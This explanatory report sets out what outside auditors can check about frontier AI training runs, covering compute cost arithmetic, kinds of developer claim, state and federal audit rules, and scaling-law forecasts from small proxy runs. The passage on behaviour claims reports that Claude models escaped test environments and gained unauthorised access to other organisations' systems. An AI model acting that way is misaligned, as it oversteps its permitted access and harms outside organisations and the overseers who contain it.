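# What an outside auditor can replicate about a frontier AI training run

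## Why a frontier training run cannot be repeated, and what is claimed about it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. A company (the developer) makes one in a training run, a computation that uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to turn a large body of data into a working model. The developer then makes claims about how much computing went into the model, what data it learned from, and what it can do. Hardly anyone outside the company saw the run, so an auditor, meaning a person or body outside the developer that checks such claims, needs a way to test them. In most of science, the natural way to test a reported result is to repeat the work. No outside auditor can afford to repeat a frontier run, and even with enough money, a second run of the same recipe would produce a different model.

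### How a developer makes a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine its output for a given input. These numbers start at random values. The training software then feeds in text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Developers report the average loss over many tokens.

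Training lowers the loss through small corrections. For each batch of tokens, the software calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, and a procedure called the optimizer moves all the parameters slightly in that direction. Each round is called an optimizer step. Most optimizers also keep running averages of earlier corrections, called the optimizer state, so each step depends on the history of the run as well as the current weights. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, mainly so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Resuming a run exactly where it stopped also requires the saved optimizer state.

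Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict a large and mostly general body of data. In the later stages, called post-training, the developer trains the model on chosen examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, while post-training has more to do with its behavior. Many safety-related claims are about post-training.

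### The example run and its price

An imaginary run makes the costs concrete. Call it the example run: a dense model of 500 billion parameters ("dense" means that every token passes through every parameter), 40 trillion tokens of data and 1 million optimizer steps, hence 40 million tokens a step. The usual measure of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Passing a token through a dense model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all:

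computing ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (5×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, the chip the industry usually uses as its unit of count, can do nearly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the example run needs 3×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 83 million chip-hours, which would cost about $170 million at $2 an hour. A cluster of 50,000 chips would take six seconds per step and about ten weeks in total. These figures cover one pretraining run without interruptions or errors. Failed runs, preliminary experiments and post-training would add to them.

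Both rates in that sum are assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same arithmetic in a slightly more explicit form:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes to useful computation, 40 percent in the example run. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining because they were considering the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The table shows the example run recalculated at both ends of their ranges, alongside a real run, xAI's Grok 4.

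| Run and assumptions | Computing (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example run, 40% utilisation, $2.00 an hour | 1.2×10^26 | 83 million | $170 million |
| Example run, 35%, $1.50 | 1.2×10^26 | 96 million | $145 million |
| Example run, 15%, $3.00 | 1.2×10^26 | 225 million | $675 million |
| Grok 4, published estimate | about 5×10^26 | 246 million | $490 million |

The Grok 4 figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Its researchers calculated the $490 million cost in two ways, from rental prices of about $2 an hour and from the wear on purchased chips plus electricity. Both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which relies on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. The Grok 4 figures also imply about 5.6×10^14 useful operations per chip per second, well above the example run's rate, so the second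 digit of any of these numbers is not very reliable. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The example run used a quarter as much computing, which makes it a fairly modest frontier run. It will soon look more modest, because the computing in frontier runs grows fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

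The same run would cost an auditor more than it would cost a developer. Developers mostly own their chips or rent them under private agreements, while an auditor has no cluster and would pay the public rental price. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), estimates based on public rental prices are about twice as high, on average, as those based on developers' own hardware costs. The sum is not large for a developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At more than $100 million a day, the example run would take up about a day and a half of that spending.

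The largest developers can therefore afford to repeat a frontier run, but auditors cannot. A developer could pay for a second run and let the auditor observe, but it would have to give up a large cluster for ten weeks. The auditor would also learn less from the second run than its price suggests, for reasons that have little to do with price.

### Obstacles other than money

Developers of frontier models seldom publish their training data or code, so an auditor would have to find a training recipe independently, and developers spend most of their money on that search. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which only some $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. If the example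 run's $170 million were a similar share of the total research spending behind it, that total would be roughly $750 million to $1.8 billion. This overstates what an auditor would need to spend, because research budgets also pay for ideas that fail and models that are never released. But Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described research experiments as essential before a company commits to a long pretraining run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

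Having the code would not be enough to repeat the run either, because it depends on so much other software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) takes 48 widely used open-source projects as a typical set of software for building and running AI models, and traces all their dependencies. It counts 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The data are also hard to reproduce. Websites change, and a supplier may alter how it cleans a data feed without telling anyone, so running the same collection script a year later will produce a different dataset. Unless the developer kept the exact data in the exact order, even the developer cannot repeat the run.

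It is hard to find 50,000 chips in one place, with fast links between them, that are free for ten weeks. The total supply of chips is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half, which leaves plenty of chips elsewhere.

Even an auditor who had the money, the code, the data in its original order and the cluster would end up with different weights. Chips working in parallel add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding in the last digit, and these small differences grow over a million steps. With ordinary software, an auditor can rebuild a program from its source and compare the two files bit by bit, usually using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that for model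 weights, a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the hash was computed, but not that the file came from the procedure the developer described.

### Repeating, reproducing and verifying

People use the word "replicate" for three different activities, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Repeating a run means carrying out the whole recipe again, including all million steps in the example. Reproducing a result means reaching the same finding with one's own run, which may be far smaller and will produce different weights. If a developer reports that a certain mixture of data lowers the loss, an auditor who sees the same effect in a model a thousand times smaller has reproduced the finding at that size, although it may not hold at full size. Verifying a record means checking that the developer's account of the original run (its logs, checkpoints and data lists) is complete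 and matches what happened. This may require some computing, but not necessarily a new model.

Since an auditor cannot repeat the run, they have to rely on reproducing results or verifying records, depending on the claim. A reproduced result supports a general statement about a training method, but it doesn't show whether this developer used the method on this model. The auditor can check that against a verified record of what the developer did, though the record doesn't show whether the method works as claimed.

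### Six kinds of claim

A **compute claim** is a statement of how much computing a run used. Developers often express it as a dollar cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI estimated from the model's benchmark scores that training used 3.6×10^25 FLOP. At the example run's rates, that much computing would take 25 million chip-hours and cost $50 million, which is consistent with Amodei's figure. The match is only modest evidence, because "a few" tens of millions could also cover half as much computing or nearly twice as much, and Epoch AI rates its own estimate as low in precision.

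A **data claim** is a statement that the developer used certain data or left them out. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion named LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion samples, as their source. Because the collection was public, outsiders could examine it. Cesarano and Monperrus report that the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it. Claims that data were left out are harder to check than claims that data were used, because confirming them requires knowledge of everything that went in rather than of a single document.

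A **procedure claim** is a claim about how the developer trained the model. MiniMax has stated that it trained its model MiniMax-M2 with numbers in an 8-bit format, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit one. Denain and Wu accepted this statement and raised the chip's assumed peak speed by about half for that model, which lowers the estimated cost by about a third. An outsider's estimate of something else can therefore depend on an unchecked procedure claim. The procedure claims of most interest for safety concern what the developer rewarded or penalised in post-training, and those have no such visible effect on the cost.

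A **lineage claim** is a statement that a given set of weights came from a particular run and no other. Amodei also made one about Claude 3.5 Sonnet when he said that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in its training. A similar practice is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Outside evidence of such practices tends to be weak. Denain and Wu note that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, but they put little weight on this because a model could pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

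A **behaviour claim** states what the model can do or tends to do. For example, Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four cases, after reaching the internet from test environments. Anthropic's admission is enough to establish that this can happen. Readers will naturally assume that there were only four cases, but an outsider would have to search the same logs that Anthropic searched to confirm it.

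Finally, an **identity claim** is a statement that the model being served is the model that was tested. Developers often make this claim implicitly, by offering a model under the name that carried the published test scores. Such claims may be worth checking. Cesarano and Monperrus note that, on one widely cited test, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent within three months, with no public record of what had changed.

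Of the six claims, those about identity and lineage connect the rest. They link the run described in the training records to the model on the server, which the tests measure. If the weights on the server came from another run, an auditor could verify every line of the example run's logs and learn nothing about the model people are using.

### Why the claims matter now

Some of these statements now have legal consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as one that may pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The example run is at twelve times the European threshold, and no plausible error would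 bring it under, but it is only 20 percent over the Californian one. A developer that reported 33 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion would arrive at 9.9×10^25 FLOP and appear to fall outside the Californian law. Many models may end up near that threshold. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that around 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

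Several American states have also begun to legislate on AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws of 2026, though its enthusiasm calls for some caution because the Coalition is a campaign group that advised on some of them. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. In California, SB 813 starts a process for writing audit standards, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only asks a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation.

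In place of a federal law, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord as four layers of control. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees all of this. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

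According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3, and the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

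These auditors are to examine the developer's controls, not the six kinds of claim as such. But some of the controls operate during training, and judging whether they worked would seem to require records of the run. It is unclear how much an auditor will be able to learn from those records. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited assessments, so she has an obvious commercial interest in strict standards, but the gap she describes is real. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different depth.

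### Honest error and deception

That difference in depth depends partly on what the auditor is guarding against. In the earlier example, the developer reports 33 trillion tokens when the run used 40 trillion. This may be an honest mistake, such as an engineer forgetting to count the tokens processed after a restart. If so, some other record will contradict the report, because nobody has arranged for the records to agree. The step counter shows 1 million steps, and each step took 40 million tokens, which makes 40 trillion. An auditor guarding against honest error can accept the developer's files as they are and check them against each other. This takes little work, and the developer has good reason to welcome it.

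Suppose the developer wanted to stay under the Californian threshold. It would have falsified the step counter too. An auditor guarding against deception has to assume that the developer knows the usual checks and has prepared its records to pass them, so agreement between two files from the same company proves very little. The auditor needs evidence that the developer could not have shaped to fit: an electricity bill from a utility, a segment of the run that the auditor picks at random after the records are fixed, or a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of the records that the developer hands over early so that any later change will show. Apart from the electricity bill, all of this requires the cooperation of the company under suspicion, and the developer has to agree to some of it before the run begins. A company that hires its first external auditor on December 31 will have made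 no such arrangement for the models it has already trained.

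## Predicting the large model's results from small training runs

An auditor cannot repeat the example run, but can train much smaller models with the same recipe and use their results to forecast what the large model should have achieved. Training runs made only to learn about a larger one are called proxy runs. If the developer's reported result is far from the forecast, either the forecast is wrong or part of the developer's account is. Proxy runs can also serve a separate purpose, testing a single training choice such as leaving out certain data. Forecasting requires fairly little from the developer and works on a model that finished training long ago. Its weakness is that pretraining loss, the result researchers forecast best, barely changes with the amount of computing once a run is as large as the example run.

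### The formula

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that pattern. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models to find it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, as with the next name a novelist picks. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. A and B set how large these penalties are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by a little over a fifth.

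Researchers often call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings. It assumes that no training token is repeated. Training on ten trillion tokens four times would count as 40 trillion in D, although a model learns less from repeated text than from new text.

### Building the ladder

The auditor first chooses a ladder, which is a series of model sizes small enough to afford to train. For the example run, which used 80 tokens per parameter, the sizes could be 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 20, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter. These fifteen runs need about 7×10^22 FLOP in total, which would cost roughly $100,000 at the rates used earlier.

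Model size and the amount of training data have to vary independently across the small runs. If every run had 80 tokens per parameter, a small model's high loss could come from its size or from its short training, and the fit could not separate the two effects. The choice of runs strongly affects the forecast. *Skaling* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to a large grid of training runs and then to an L-shaped part of it, with small models trained on plenty of data and larger models on little. The error in the far extrapolation was four times as large with the L-shaped set. A newer formula from the same paper cut the L-shaped set's error to about a sixth, but it was barely more accurate than the Chinchilla formula when fitted to the full grid.

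Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) note in *A hitchhiker's guide to scaling law estimation* that a scaling law typically requires models that differ only in parameter count and training size, with the same architecture and the same kind of training data.

The learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step, is an exception because its best value changes with model size. The auditor can try several rates at each size, or use a method that rescales the network so that the best rate for a small model also suits a large one. Trying five rates on the three smallest sizes would raise the cost by only about a quarter. A third option is to fit a scaling law to the best settings. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) did this for learning rate, batch size and model size, then checked the resulting loss forecast by training one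 larger model at about 8×10^19 FLOP.

The same paper shows how careless settings can bias a ladder. A long warm-up (the opening period in which the learning rate gradually rises) and large batches both made small models perform worse than they could have. If these settings hurt only the small models, the curve is too steep and the forecast of the large model's loss is too low. An auditor could then accuse an honest developer of reporting too high a loss.

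Software then fits the curve by searching for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the predicted losses closest to the observed ones. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the two using the Huber loss, a measure of error that squares small misses but counts large ones in proportion to their size, so that one odd run has limited influence on the curve.

Before trusting the curve, the auditor should fit it without the largest runs and check how well it predicts them. On our ladder, that means predicting the 8-billion-parameter models from the four smaller sizes. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool for runs in a stage between pretraining and post-training, lets the reader drop the largest of the small runs from a fit. Dropping the first makes the predictions for the held-out models worse, and after a few more the fit collapses. The auditor should therefore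 spend most of the budget on the largest runs in the ladder.

The auditor can estimate the error range by bootstrapping. Each round draws runs at random from the set, allowing repeats, and fits the formula again to produce a new forecast. The spread of the forecasts after a few thousand rounds gives the error range. This range reflects noise in the runs but not the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape. Fifteen runs are also few for a formula with five unknowns, so an auditor who can afford more should add them.

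### What the developer has to provide

The auditor needs the architecture, the optimizer settings, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and a random sample of the training data. The largest proxy run in the ladder would use 640 billion tokens, 1.6 percent of the example run's data. The developer also has to state the final loss of the base model (the model after pretraining) on an evaluation set, a fixed body of text kept out of training. It is better for the auditor to choose this text, because a developer that chose it could add similar text to the data sample, which would lower every loss on the ladder.

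The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the text is split. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well overall will have a loss of 2.00 instead of 1.80. That difference is at least ten times as large as any effect of missing data in the next calculation.

### Two fits to the same runs

Published scaling-law coefficients can be unreliable, which matters to an auditor who lacks the developer's data and might use them instead. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit behind the Chinchilla law without the original measurements. They read the position and colour of each dot in a chart from the original paper's PDF and converted the colour into a loss, accurate to about 0.01. This gave them 240 usable runs, which the published formula did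 not fit.

There were two causes. The paper had printed rounded coefficients, and the fitting software had stopped too early because the original team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The team later confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper reported such narrow error ranges. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that ranges that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

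The table shows the results of applying both sets of coefficients to the example run, with N = 5×10^11 and D = 4×10^13. The original coefficients are the more precise ones that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the paper's source files.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
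| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| Predicted loss | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Predicted loss with a third of the tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

(With the rounded coefficients that the original paper printed, the first prediction is 1.80.)

The two formulas are 0.09 apart, but within the range of the original experiments the difference is too small to notice. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both give 2.53. They separate only outside that range, and the example run has about 30 times the parameters and 80 times the tokens of the largest values tried in 2022. Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect when quite different models fit the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the term to scaling laws.

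If the developer claims 40 trillion tokens but used only a third of them, the loss would rise by 0.020 according to the first fit and by 0.011 according to the second. Both figures are much smaller than the gap between the fits, and also smaller than the standard error of E, which Besiroglu and colleagues put at 0.03 even with 240 runs. The data penalty makes up only one to three percent of the loss at this size, so even a large change in the amount of data barely changes the loss. An auditor who checks the claim with published coefficients will learn almost nothing about whether it is true.

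Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice holds despite the dispute over coefficients. They recommended increasing parameters and tokens at the same rate, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, and the corrected fit gives the same ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice after altering the original analysis in various ways. But advice on how to split a computing budget can be sound even if the predicted loss is off by 0.09.

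### Fitting on the developer's own data

A competent auditor would fit new coefficients instead of using someone else's from 2022. Training a ladder of small models on the developer's own data, with its tokenizer and architecture, removes most of the uncertainty about E, the irreducible loss, and forecasts of this kind have a good record.

OpenAI made an early prediction of this kind for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss soon after the large run began. It measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was accurate, though OpenAI checked it itself.

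A better test comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of its models, reports that the project registered a forecast of the loss before training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was based on models trained with 300 times less compute, and it was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss.

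For the example run, an error of 0.2 percent is about 0.004, less than a twentieth of the gap between the two published fits. To extrapolate only as far as Marin did, the auditor would need a top rung of about 29 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens, which would add some $560,000 to the ladder's cost. The auditor would also need a much larger data sample, nearly 6 percent of the whole. Marin's target was 1,200 times smaller than the example run, so the auditor would be assuming that the forecasts stay this accurate at a scale where no outsider has tested them.

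If they do, an auditor could detect some false claims. The table gives the change in loss that three of them would produce, with the range taken from the two fits. The first is the earlier case of a developer trying to stay under the Californian threshold. The third is a developer claiming to be at the European threshold, and the calculation assumes that the developer understated model size and data by the same factor.

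| Developer's claim | What the run used | Reported loss compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 33 trillion tokens | 40 trillion | 0.002 to 0.003 lower |
| 40 trillion tokens | 13.3 trillion | 0.011 to 0.020 higher |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.2×10^26 FLOP | 0.035 to 0.046 lower |

The twelvefold lie changes the loss by about ten times the forecast error, so the auditor should catch it. The auditor would probably also detect the missing two-thirds of the data. But the auditor could not detect a developer slightly understating its token count to pass under the Californian threshold, because the effect is smaller than the error of the best forecast on record. The same formula can serve as a quick plausibility test for the losses in a submitted training record, though it would also miss small misstatements there.

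The forecast assumes that the auditor received the recipe the developer used. A developer that wants to exaggerate how much compute it used can hand over a slightly worse recipe, which raises the forecast loss to match the model's actual loss. Hiding compute is harder, because the model's loss is then suspiciously low. The developer has to supply a better recipe than its own, and few companies leave a much better recipe unused. The easiest way to cheat would be to supply a cleaner sample of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025 on small runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. They measured task scores instead of loss, and found that six years of better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. To hide a twelvefold understatement of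 compute, the sample would have to improve on the real data by about as much as public data improved in those six years. A smaller understatement would need only slightly cleaner data, so the auditor should draw the sample, not the developer.

Small runs can produce a wrong forecast even when the developer has disclosed its recipe honestly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small runs and much more in large ones. He illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. In his example, the efficiency gain is 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25 FLOP. A ladder of small runs that stops too low would miss most of such a gain. The large model would then perform better than forecast, which is also what an auditor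 would see if the developer had used more compute than it reported.

### From loss to task scores

To check a behaviour claim with proxy runs, the auditor has to convert loss into a task score. The usual method has two steps. The first predicts the model's loss on the correct answers to a task, using a formula much like the one above. The second converts this task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. On a multiple-choice test with four options, accuracy starts near the 25 percent expected from guessing, rises quickly as task loss falls, then levels off near the top.

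Bhagia and colleagues used this method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) to predict the accuracy of two open models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the small models took 1 percent as much computing as training the two target models. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four other tasks.

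The larger misses occur partly because the curve is steep in the middle. Suppose accuracy rises by 70 points while the task loss falls by 0.4. An error of 0.02 in the predicted task loss then becomes an error of 3.5 points in accuracy, which is often more than the difference between two competing models. The ladder can also end too low. If every proxy model still scores at chance, the auditor has only the flat part of the curve and cannot tell where the rise begins.

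Lourie, Hu and Cho give a more general reason for doubt in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reanalyzed existing data on how task scores change with loss and found a predictable pattern in only 39 percent of cases. In other cases the scores jumped, stayed flat or got worse. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using a different validation set, could change the trend completely. This is consistent with the success of Bhagia and colleagues, because scores on some tasks are predictable. But an auditor needs to know in advance which tasks those are, and the tasks of most concern for safety are often new, with no record of past forecasts.

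Marin also forecasts scores on three common tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics). It combines its own ladder with patterns observed across other models. Larger models from other developers help fill in the upper part of the curve, which a short ladder doesn't reach. This method assumes that test scores depend on loss in the same way for the audited model as for the others, and a developer's post-training may well change that relationship.

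### Forecasting reinforcement learning

The Chinchilla law covers pretraining alone. In reinforcement learning the model's score on its training task has a ceiling, so a power law is a poor fit. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after C units of compute, R₀ is its starting value, and R_max is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B (unrelated to the B in the pretraining formula) sets how steeply it improves. The project used more than 400,000 chip-hours, or more than $800,000 worth at $2 an hour. In the largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted the run's course up to 100,000.

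This forecast helps a developer decide whether to continue a run, but for an auditor it is much weaker than the pretraining forecasts. It covers only a doubling of compute, while Marin's covered a factor of 300. It also starts from the model under study. An auditor who trains an 8-billion-parameter model learns about that model's ceiling, but a 500-billion-parameter model's ceiling could be much higher. Khatri and colleagues found that some recipe choices change the ceiling while others mostly change how fast the model approaches it, so a recipe that leads early may finish behind.

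The developer would also have to share its practice problems and the programs that score the answers, which are often among its best-guarded assets. Even then, the forecast would apply only to problems of the same type. An auditor who could predict the model's score on mathematics would still know little about whether it would behave well in an office network.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist gave outsiders a rare look at frontier pretraining losses by reporting measurements of the company's base models (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of 2.1, which means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki argued for using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards.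 He wants developers to agree on limits and not to pass each one until their ability to monitor models has reached a set milestone.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, under 0.8 for current models and 0.76 for a newer one. All are well below E, which is supposed to be the lowest possible loss, in both Chinchilla fits. This does not contradict the fits, because OpenAI tested on its own program code, which is far more predictable than general text, and losses on different texts are not directly comparable.

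*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI systems, covers loss figures for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Loss across these models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The factor depends on how one draws the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

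It is tempting to read a sudden increase in computing into this, but the data cannot support that. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and without it an outsider has to guess too much. One missing number is the floor. On the best split between size and data, the Chinchilla formula implies that the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to

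C^(−αβ/(α+β)),

where C is computing. With Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients the exponent is −0.178. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5, the part above it fell from 0.41 for GPT-4 to 0.26 for the newer model, which would take 13 times as much computing. If the floor is 0.65, it fell from 0.26 to 0.11, and the answer is about 125 times. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the floor, as KIberblick reports. Even these figures borrow an exponent from other data and assume that OpenAI's methods stayed the same for three years, which they certainly did not.

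In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for the bend in the curve. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. gw cites a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a model from about March 2026 brought together two years of research. This seems a reasonable default explanation, though gw doesn't claim to know that it is true. The loss curve would look much the same if research itself had sped up.

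The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o, and notes that the company admits its test set is small. Others objected that recent models have an advantage on a test made of code because they train on more of it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study of 19 models whose weights are public, partly addresses this last objection. Ivanov measured the models' losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, corrected for tokenizers, and found that the choice of text made little difference to his results.

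The one firm conclusion from the chart is that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an even clearer example. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov measured the effect for open models. Among models with equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. An auditor who confirmed the example run's loss to the third decimal place would still know little about what the finished model can do.

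Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's release but stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's account of METR's analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so the curves don't show which has the better base model.

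Both curves still need checking. Outsiders have neither OpenAI's test set, which is private code, nor the weights of the base models. If OpenAI added the parameters, tokens and FLOP behind each point, an auditor could check whether the figures are consistent with one another, but checking the losses would require access to the models.

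## Testing stated training choices on small models

Small training runs can also answer a causal question: does a training choice have the effect that the developer attributes to it? Suppose the developer of the example run says that it filtered dangerous biology text out of the pretraining data, and that the model therefore lacks dangerous biological knowledge. That "therefore" depends on three premises:

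1. In small models, this filter removes the knowledge.
2. The effect holds at the size of the example run.
3. The developer applied this filter to the example run's data.

Small training runs can establish that a filter the developer says it used works in small models, and sometimes they give good reason to expect the same of large ones, but they can't show that the developer used it.

### The paired experiment

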